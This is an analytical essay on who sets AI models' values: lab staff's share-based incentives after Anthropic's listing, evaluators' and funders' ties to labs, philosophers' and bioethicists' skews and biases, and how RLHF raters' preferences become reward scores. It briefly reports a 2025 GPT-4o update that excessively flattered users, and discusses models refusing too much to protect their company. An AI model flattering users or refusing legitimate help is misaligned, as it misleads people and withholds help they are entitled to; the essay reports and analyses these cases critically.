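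Anthropic has disclosed more, because it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the company's prospectus that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. On 30 June, outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about half of that was in vested options. Holders could buy shares at an average price of $2.89. Some employees and other shareholders sold shares at about $25.91 in April, and the company sold new shares to the public at $83 in November.

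Anthropic's staff reportedly hold a combined $232 billion in equity, an average of nearly $44 million each (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is misleading, since people who joined in 2021 probably own far more than people who joined last summer, and the prospectus doesn't show how the equity is divided. But even an employee with a tenth of the average would have more than $4 million.

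Anthropic staff can't sell all their shares at once. They could sell 10 per cent on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year. These restrictions make insider trading harder, but they also tie employees' wealth to the share price for months after they help to write a rule or approve a release.

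Each co-founder has pledged to give 80 per cent of their stake to philanthropy, though IBTimes UK notes that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. A pledge weakens personal greed as a motive but doesn't remove the interest in a high share price, because someone who expects to save lives with the money has a strong reason to want more of it.

OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as calling this an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety. He later warned that investors' short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to a Turkish report, Yeniçağ's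 *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*. Lab heads rarely admit so directly that ownership can affect such decisions. The delay may also have been convenient, since markets were nervous about AI shares and, according to SmartAsset, a reported private funding round could raise the money without a listing.

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

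Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, told former employees that they would keep their vested equity, and released them from the clause unless it bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In 2025 California passed a law, written by Scott Wiener, that bars the largest developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law would not protect an employee who told a newspaper that a chatbot flatters its users.

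Former employees who did not criticise OpenAI's rules before the change may have approved of them, or they may have been protecting their savings.

### What a delayed release costs an employee

An invented example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a policy employee at a listed lab has an award of 20,000 shares, half of them vested. At $100 a share, the full award is worth $2 million. Her team must decide whether to release a new model now or spend three months fixing a safety problem. If the delay pushes the share price down by 8 per cent, she loses $160,000 on paper, which is more than six months' pay on a salary of $300,000. An 8 per cent fall is modest by recent standards. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

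Equity doesn't always favour a quick release. Suppose a lab employee holds $2 million in shares, and delaying a model to fix a flaw would cost her $160,000. Releasing it without the fix might cause an accident that would cut the share price by 40 per cent, costing her $800,000. If the delay removes that risk, her own money is a reason to wait whenever the chance of an accident is above 20 per cent, since 20 per cent of $800,000 is $160,000.

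Yet a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident is far more than most people outside the company would accept. The difference arises because her financial stake accounts for harm to others only when that harm lowers the share price. Owning shares therefore gives her some reason to guard against conspicuous disasters, which can bring lawsuits and headlines, but almost none to avoid slightly worsening the lives of many people who never trace the cause.

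The stake also affects whether she speaks up. If she quits in protest, she loses the unvested half of her award, worth $1 million, whether or not anyone fixes the problem.

### Where interest could tilt a model's values

A company's financial interests could make its model refuse too much or too little. A model that refuses too often loses customers, while one that gives bad medical advice may bring a lawsuit. The cheapest policy may be to refuse when the company could be blamed for an answer and to answer freely otherwise. A user who needed the medical answer is left worse off by the refusal, and usually nobody reports it.

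Companies also gain when people like talking to a model and come back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of its release, after users publicly mocked the model for excessive flattery. The company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, including thumbs-up ratings. This could happen without anyone there wanting a flattering model, because the team's measure happened to reward what was good for business, and people are slower to question a measure when it is rising. A smaller increase in warmth might not have drawn the same public reaction.

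Self-interest could also affect which effects staff count as harms. A company's rules may stop a model from writing phishing emails but not from replacing translators, and an employee who proposed a limit on replacing translators would be proposing to shrink the company's market. Staff could also have honest reasons to reject that limit, since cheaper translation benefits many people. AI experts in the Pew survey were much less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Self-interest and sincere belief both favor having no limit here, so an outsider can't tell which one shaped the rules.

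A company's interest is most obvious when its model discusses the company itself or the laws that might bind it. *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise asks it to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. Claude should therefore help a journalist with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another firm. An outsider can check this by asking for both stories and comparing them. Answers about regulation are harder to check this way, because a fair answer doesn't have to be equally favourable to every bill.

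### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people with a stake in a question can judge it fairly when they try. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One participant acted for the injured rider and the other for the driver. Each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

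Everyone had the same documents and a reason to guess accurately, so their stake seems to have changed how they took in the evidence, not just what they claimed in negotiation. Lab employees are like the first group, because they know whom they work for before they read anything. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, warning people about the bias did not help, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case brought the two sides closer. A team writing a model specification could easily list the weaknesses of its own case too.

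These participants were students playing for small sums, so professionals may behave differently. The same researchers also studied wage negotiations in Pennsylvania school districts. Unions and school boards each listed comparable districts to support their case, and the unions' lists had higher average salaries. This fits the laboratory result, though some negotiators may have deliberately chosen favorable comparisons.

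Requiring people to disclose their interests, a natural remedy for such bias, made advice more biased in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested an average of about $16. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they knew that participants would learn of this incentive. Participants who were told of the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough, so their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 for those who weren't told. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate because participants had been warned.

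Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict declined it more often when they would have to disclose it. A lab could apply this by offering cash instead of shares to the people who approve its model's rules, or by having them step aside from decisions that directly affect the company's value. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has five "financially disinterested" members, according to *Anthropic's S-1* from the investor site Augment. The trust helps choose the company's directors, but it does not write Claude's constitution. OpenAI's statement that its goals include protecting its licence to operate is welcome, but the coin experiment suggests that readers who know about this interest will still make too little allowance for it.

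### Careers and funders in safety research

Safety researchers who own no shares can still have an interest in what the labs think of them. The field is small and has few employers, so a researcher who publishes a harsh finding about OpenAI may be criticising a future employer, or the current employer of someone who will review their next grant application.

The same problem affects organisations that test models for the labs. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring in teams from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models' safety, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Outside evaluators need a company's cooperation to test a model before release, so a company that disliked their conclusions could stop inviting them. METR says that it does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still depends on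 them for this access. People also move between labs and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators would find it hard to hire staff otherwise, because few people learn to test the most advanced models outside the labs.

Medicine offers some evidence that financial dependence can bias research. A 2017 review by the Cochrane collaboration, which assesses medical research, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report favourable results. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because drug companies often design the trials they sponsor and can influence which ones are published, whereas evaluators such as METR choose many of their own tests.

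Funding also connects the field to the labs. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz's fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. This doesn't show that any grant depended on an investment. The connection could grow if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to donate. IBTimes UK reports that the company has also transferred about 847 million shares to a subsidiary called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If even a small part of such wealth goes to safety research, organisations that judge Anthropic's models may come to depend on Anthropic's share price.

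Career interests don't all favour the labs. Safety organisations raise money by persuading donors that AI is dangerous, and a researcher who concluded that the danger was small would weaken the case for their own job. An evaluator might therefore be lenient towards a particular company but alarmist about AI in general. Both tendencies could affect a model's rules. Leniency could make evaluators slow to call a release unsafe, and alarmism could make refusing requests over unlikely misuse seem more necessary than it is.

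### Brennan's unselfish voters

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed*, Brennan argues that doubtful empirical assumptions underlie the objection that epistocracy would help the advantaged. According to Ingham and Wiens, he thinks selfish voting is the most likely way a privileged electorate would favour itself, but argues that voters, on average, don't vote selfishly. A wealthy electorate might therefore not favour the wealthy.

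Political scientists have found a good deal of support for Brennan's claim about voters. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in 1990 and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on Americans' political opinions. But they and others found exceptions when the stakes were large and clear. Homeowners who stood to save a lot of money were more likely to support property tax cuts, and smokers were more likely to oppose cigarette taxes. A lab employee whose shares may rise or fall with a decision seems closer to those homeowners than to the typical voter.

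Voters also have much less reason to be selfish, because one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a voter would lose $160,000 under one candidate, the same amount the delay cost the employee in the invented example, and has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Voting for that candidate costs the voter less than two cents on average. If the employee's support would make a delay ten percentage points more likely, supporting it costs her $16,000 on average, a million times as much. People's generosity as voters is therefore poor evidence of what they will do when being generous costs them $16,000.

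A comment on Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* makes a similar point against epistocracy. If only a small group chosen by lottery could vote, each vote would be much more likely to decide the result, and people would vote more selfishly than their survey answers suggest. Brennan's evidence comes from large electorates, so it may not hold for some of the smaller ones he discusses.

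His reply does hold for many smaller decisions in a model specification. Whether a model may tell a white lie has no visible effect on a share price, so an employee can decide it on its merits without losing money. Career pressures are probably stronger here, such as wanting a manager's approval or wanting one's feature to do well in tests. The reply is weakest for releases, delays and safeguards that would drive customers away, because a few people make those decisions and the value of their holdings may change as a result.

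Elections also check selfishness without relying on voters to be generous. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. A lab's customers can leave, so the company has some reason to consider their interests. But people who are affected by a model without using it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it, can't vote on how the lab is run or take their business elsewhere.

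### Staff who act against their financial interest

Some employees have acted in ways that seem to go against their financial interest. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling on the United States to control the pace of AI development because they were concerned that the technology could advance faster than humans could oversee it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had been willing to give up most of his family's wealth.

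These people probably meant what they said. Slower development could reduce the value of their shares, and an employee who criticises the industry's speed may annoy a manager. If self-interest controlled their judgement, they would not have signed or left. The letter is also evidence that lab staff can see the case for restraining their own companies.

Signing the letter was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, however. Nobody lost shares by signing, and having 1,100 signatures gave each person some protection. A limit that bound every company might not even hurt the signatories financially, since it could preserve the leading companies' advantage. For Anthropic staff, the letter was also close to their employer's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that September arguing for a slower pace, and KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to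 sell shares to the public* points out that the company filed for its listing only weeks later. The signatories also don't represent all lab staff. Even if all 1,100 had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff.

Resignations are much stronger evidence of sincerity, but they can leave a company's remaining staff less inclined to object. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think it is moving too fast. If 30 of those 100 leave, the share of doubters falls from 10 per cent to about 7, and the people who gave up the most money to act on their judgement are no longer there to help write the rules.

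Altman has also promised to resist financial pressure. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him as willing to tell investors that a decision is "extremely against your financial interest right now". His promise matters more than an employee's signature because he has the power to keep it, but he also promised to find a way to make investors "a bunch of money in the future".

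Wealth may eventually make some employees more independent. Someone who has sold $10 million of shares can risk annoying a manager more easily than a colleague with a mortgage, a work visa and three years left to vest. Palazzolo raises the possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the newly rich will leave altogether. Anthropic could test whether money affects its staff's judgement by comparing each employee's objections to releases before and after they sell their shares.

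## Professional ethicists as a skewed group of experts

A company that doubted its engineers' judgement about values could turn to professional ethicists instead. Ethicists study moral trade-offs for a living. Most work for universities, so they lose no money when a lab delays a release. They also publish their arguments, so rivals can challenge those arguments. But ethicists may share blind spots too. Philosophers and bioethicists have surveyed their own fields, so the evidence about ethicists is better than that about any AI company's staff.

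### What philosophers are like and what they think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 in which 1,785 of the 7,685 professional philosophers invited (23 per cent) answered at least 50 questions. About a fifth of the respondents were women. Three-quarters of those who gave a nationality came from six English-speaking countries, and neither China nor India is among the 25 nationalities listed separately. The skew in nationality is partly because, outside the English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only people who publish in English. An American AI company would probably hire ethicists from much the same pool.

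Eric Schwitzgebel and Carolyn Dicey Jennings reported in 2017 that ethics and political philosophy are closer to gender parity than the rest of philosophy, so these figures probably overstate the share of men among ethicists.

| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
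| God | Atheism, 67% | Theism, 19% |
| Politics | Socialism, 53% | Capitalism, 30% |
| Eating animals | Permissible, 48% | Wrong to eat meat, or any animal product, 45% |
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

Philosophers divide almost evenly among the three main moral theories, which base ethics on character (virtue ethics), duties (deontology) or results (consequentialism), but they mostly agree on several practical questions that split the public. In a Gallup poll that same autumn, 55 per cent of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder, and in 2022 Gallup found that 81 per cent believed in God. These comparisons are rough, because only about half the philosophers were American and Gallup worded its questions differently, but the gaps are too large for these differences to explain fully.

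Philosophers who didn't answer the survey may think differently from those who did. To check, Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialisms, and few results moved by more than three percentage points. They warn that other biases in who replied probably remain.

Philosophers lean strongly left. Schwitzgebel checked the voter registrations of 375 philosophers in several American states in 2008 and found that 87 per cent were Democrats and 8 per cent Republicans. Ten years later, Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues surveyed 794 people on an international philosophy mailing list for *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy* (2020). Two-thirds of the respondents were in Europe, and more than a third were graduate students. Three-quarters placed themselves on the left, 11 per cent in the centre and 14 per cent on the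 right. The 280 who worked on ethics were slightly further left than the whole group. Of all respondents, 87 per cent were white.

Peters and colleagues also asked philosophers how they treat political opponents. Among left-leaning respondents, 56 per cent said that they would, at least occasionally, hold a right-leaning outlook against one of two equally qualified job candidates. Among right-leaning respondents, 46 per cent said the same about left-leaning candidates. Since there are about five left-leaning philosophers for every right-leaning one, bias against right-leaning candidates has far more influence on who gets hired. Respondents in general were also more reluctant to defend their own argument if it led to a right-leaning conclusion. The study relied on volunteers' reports of what they would do and did not observe their behaviour.

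### Bioethicists and the American public

Bioethicists advise hospitals, regulators and researchers, so their work is closer than most philosophers' to writing rules for a model. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 of them in the United States and found the field less diverse than the American population and even other academic disciplines. Bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion permissible but less likely to approve of paying organ donors, so they aren't simply more permissive.

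This could affect a model's answers. Suppose a user who needs money asks whether it would be wrong to sell a kidney if that were legal. A bioethicist drafting the model's guidance might want it to warn about the risk of exploitation. A member of the public might think that adults may do as they like with their kidneys, and find the warning patronising.

People inside and outside the field have raised something like the demographic objection. Pierson, quoted by Kusterbeck, says that a homogeneous field lacks the experience to deal fully with complex ethical issues, and that this undermines its legitimacy. Cranston (2024) writes in *At the Table or On the Menu*, an article for a Christian medical association, that the survey confirmed his worst suspicions about how far left bioethics is.

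But a group can also differ from the public because it has better reasons, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reviews a survey in which 60 per cent of American ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. All three groups are highly educated, so education alone doesn't explain the differences. Perhaps ethicists know the arguments about animal suffering and find them convincing. Or perhaps people who already worried about animals were more likely to take up ethics, just as people who fear AI may be more likely to take up safety research. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

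### Order and wording

Psychologists can test moral judgement without deciding which moral views are correct. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and see whether the answers change.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. When the switch case came first, 24 per cent rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent when the push case came first. The order affected philosophers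 about as much as it affected everyone else.

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. For some participants, Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the same outcomes by how many people would die. Philosophers chose the gamble 32 per cent of the time when the wording was about saving people and 79 per cent of the time when it was about people dying. The other academics chose it 43 and 83 per cent of the time.

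Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would make philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the problems, or claimed expertise on them, were no less affected. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the trolley cases equivalently rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second, though that comparison included only 99 people.

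In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. They concluded, as reprinted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2021), that both groups were clearly susceptible but that the ethicists were less biased in two of the five cases. One of those cases involved a saving-or-killing wording much like the one that had swayed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers.

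These experiments show that training in ethics does little to prevent some simple mistakes, but not that ethicists are worse than anyone else. The tasks are also artificial. Participants typically spent about a minute on each question, while people who write a model specification revise it for months and argue about it with colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect the leading writers on the trolley problem to change their verdicts when the cases are reordered.

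A company could easily guard against order effects by giving its reviewers the same test cases in different orders. Correcting for temperament would be harder. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that the link between personality and opinions about free will persisted among experts. Temperament, unlike the order of cases, can differ between a profession and the public, so it is the sort of trait that the demographic objection is about.

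### Whether ethicists behave better

Schwitzgebel and Rust asked whether studying ethics makes people behave better. They combined 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers, on behaviour such as voting, answering students' emails, paying conference fees, giving blood and leaving rubbish in meeting rooms. They classed 20.8 per cent of the ethicists' actions as breaches of a norm, compared with 21.1 per cent of the other philosophers'. Most of the individual measures showed no clear difference, though ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries.

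Ethicists held stricter views than other professors but were no more likely to act on them. Only 9 per cent thought a typical professor need not give anything to charity, compared with about a quarter of the other professors. Although 60 per cent of ethicists disapproved of regularly eating the meat of mammals, 37 per cent said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors in other departments. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* describes a replication among professors at German-speaking universities, which also found that ethicists had stricter standards but did not behave better.

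This evidence matters less for AI than it may seem to, because an ethicist who eats beef might still be right that eating beef is wrong, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. Daily Nous (2017) summarises an argument that expecting ethicists to live by their conclusions would discourage them from reaching demanding ones. But the findings weaken the case for giving ethicists power on the grounds that studying ethics makes people more trustworthy. A company that relied on its ethicists' good character to resist commercial pressure would have no evidence that they are better at this than anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Rust did not test resistance to pressure, and they allow that ethicists might be better in ways their studies didn't measure.

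### Company money and company philosophers

University ethicists are less independent of the AI industry than they appear. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied computer science faculty at four leading universities in the United States and Canada. Among those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money directly from large technology companies, and the share was similar among those who had published on ethics or fairness. The study covered computer scientists, not moral philosophers, and did not show that the funding changed anyone's conclusions.

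Companies have also paid for ethics research directly. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million to help found an institute for the ethics of AI. OpenAI later gave researchers at Duke University $1 million over three years for work on AI systems that predict people's moral judgements. The researchers included the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had used evidence of framing effects to question how far people can trust their moral intuitions. Funding like this may influence which questions researchers ask more than which answers they give. An AI company can more easily support a project on predicting moral judgements than one on whether it should sell its product.

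Some philosophers now work at AI companies. Google DeepMind has employed the political philosopher Iason Gabriel for years. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who led the writing of Claude's constitution, have doctorates in philosophy from New York University and Oxford respectively. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025, after publishing an essay about his reasons for going and his misgivings. Their training answers the complaint that engineers are setting values without having studied ethics. But both studied at elite universities in the English-speaking world, and as Anthropic employees they have the same interest in the company as their colleagues, presumably including shares.

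An ethicist inside a company also depends on its managers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Tenured university ethicists have much less to fear, but they have less access to the models and no say in the rules.

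### What can be said for ethicists

Philosophers are good at noticing that an attractive answer is wrong. Psychologists measure this with short puzzles. For example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In *One Way To Do Philosophy*, Byrd reports that in a sample of 4,000 people, those with training in philosophy scored up to three times as well on such tests as those without it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophy may teach this skill or attract people who already have it, but the difference doesn't matter to a company that wants someone to find flaws in a draft rule.

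Ethicists also disagree with one another, which ought to protect them from shared mistakes. If a Kantian and a utilitarian both reject a rule, their agreement should count for more than agreement between two people with the same theory. Philosophers disagree enough about theory for this to matter, so their agreement on practical questions could be a sign that they are right.

Philosophers with different theories often have the same politics, which might explain why they agree. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues, which suggests that theory has some influence. But people may also choose principles to fit verdicts they have already reached. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 22 per cent of philosophers who had read about pushing a man to his death said that harming someone face to face is better than harming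 them impersonally, compared with 32 per cent of those who had read about dropping him through a trapdoor. The other academics showed no clear effect, so the philosophers may have been quicker to adjust a principle to match a case.

Disagreement in the profession also doesn't help if the panel doesn't include it. Suppose a company picks nine philosophers at random from those who answered Bourget and Chalmers's question about abortion. If 82 per cent think that first-trimester abortion is permissible, the panel will have a majority for that view about 99 times in 100. A similar panel would rarely have a majority for any single moral theory, but users ask about abortion rather than theory.

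The best defence of consulting ethicists, despite their skew, is that anyone can check an argument, whoever makes it. Suppose a draft tells a model to discourage users from anything that will end their lives, and also to respect their choices about medical treatment. An ethicist points out that both rules apply to a kidney patient who wants to stop dialysis, and that there is a long-standing distinction between killing oneself and declining treatment. An engineer, a nurse or a priest can see the conflict once it is described. The ethicist's politics, salary and shares don't affect whether the two rules conflict.

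This works well for conflicts and inconsistencies but less well for the premises of an argument. People deciding whether the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally eventually rely on what seems plausible to them, and Peters and colleagues note that such judgements are especially open to influence from values. Checking also depends on somebody making the opposing argument. If philosophers are reluctant to defend right-leaning conclusions, a weak argument for a left-leaning one may survive because nobody challenges it.

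### A voice or the decision

These strengths support giving ethicists a voice. Someone who is good at finding flaws needs to see the draft and be heard, but doesn't need the power to approve it. Once the ethicist has explained the problem with the dialysis rule, the others can judge the explanation for themselves. Letting ethicists decide would mean following them even when they have failed to persuade anyone else, which requires trusting their judgement as well as their arguments. The experiments give little reason for that trust, and the surveys give some reason to doubt their judgement on questions such as abortion, religion and politics.

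Bourget and Chalmers, both philosophers, say that a survey of philosophers might help people find the truth if philosophy tended to converge on it, but that it isn't clear whether philosophy does. They found little overall change in the views of people who answered both of their surveys, which were eleven years apart.

A company also has to choose its ethicists. In the Bourget and Chalmers survey, 56 per cent of philosophers said that one should not push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and 22 per cent said one should. A company that hires a philosopher from the 22 per cent will get different advice from one that hires from the 56 per cent, and the person who makes the hire may have no training in ethics. Calling the result expert judgement would hide that a manager had picked the expert. Askell and Carlsmith partly avoided this problem, because Claude's constitution does not commit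 it to one moral theory and asks it to treat moral questions as open.

In the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely. He argued against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Ethicists can help to draft fair principles and explain what follows from them, but they can't endorse them on other people's behalf.

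A defender could fairly reply that ethicists who can only advise are easy to ignore, as Gebru's case suggests, and that somebody has to settle thousands of small questions the public will never consider. Ethicists could decide minor cases under rules that others have approved, if other people can reopen those decisions. On larger questions, companies could be required to publish their ethicists' objections along with their answers. That would make the ethicists harder to ignore and let outsiders with different politics judge whether the objections were any good.

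## Paid raters and the instructions they follow

A company can ignore its ethicists' advice, but its training software uses raters' choices directly. A rater who spends ten minutes comparing two answers may therefore affect a model more than a professor who spends a month on a memo. Whether the rater is setting the model's values depends on how much the choice reflects the rater's own judgment.

### From a choice to a score

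*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of its answers to the same question. The software split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. For each pair, it adjusted the reward model to reduce −log P(W over L), where W is the answer the rater preferred, L is the other one, and P is the chance of that choice, worked out from the two scores as before. This number is large if the reward model scores L much higher than W, and close to zero if it scores W much higher than L. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

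In an invented example of rater disagreement, a user asks whether to lend her brother money for a third time. Answer A advises her to set a limit, and answer B starts from what family members owe one another. In a large pool of raters, 70 per cent prefer A, and the other 30 per cent, who share a different upbringing, prefer B. They split the same way on 100 similar questions.

| Who judges each question | Labels for A | Labels for B | Lead in score that the reward model learns for A |
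|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, picked at random | about 70 | about 30 | 0.85 |
| Majority of three raters | about 78 | about 22 | 1.29 |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100 | 0 | grows for as long as training continues |

Under majority voting, adding raters removes more of the smaller group's view. If everyone votes and 30 per cent disagree with the majority, their disagreement doesn't appear in the data. Using one rater per question preserves the split, but the reward model's input is only questions and answers, so it can't learn that the dissent came from one group.

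The last step of training can still erase the split. If the language model balanced score against penalty perfectly, a lead of 0.85 would multiply the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which gives about e^42, so B would almost disappear. Real training stops well short of a perfect balance but also shifts the odds toward A.

To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues warned that following the average rater may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority group, and suggested giving more weight to the preferences of raters from that group.

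Developers also decide whether to count how strongly raters prefer an answer. In *Decoding Alignment*, an audit of the public documentation for six model families, Chalkidis (2025) reports that Anthropic's 2022 project asked raters how strong their preferences were, then dropped the weakest and counted the rest equally. Seven raters who moderately prefer an answer would therefore outvote three who find it insulting. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, so a strong preference pushed the two answers' scores further apart.

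### The raters of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It tested applicants on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and replying tactfully to difficult questions. It looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time, though it did not apply this cut-off strictly. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of respondents, and Americans 17 per cent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project whose raters were more likely to be white and American.

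For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recruited American raters, mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to Chalkidis, 68 per cent were white, about 80 per cent were 45 or younger and more than 70 per cent had degrees. Anthropic separately paid 324 Americans to provoke its models into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of them produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what those 50 people thought of trying.

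Like AI researchers, these raters were younger and better educated than the public. But OpenAI's raters probably differed from its researchers in nationality, since two-fifths of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, which is unlikely to have been true of the researchers.

### The contracting business in 2025 and 2026

Companies have published much less about their raters since 2023. Chalkidis found no further details on OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards, and in its later documents, Anthropic says little more than that it uses several data-work platforms. Most public information about raters in 2025 and 2026 comes from job advertisements, journalists and lawsuits.

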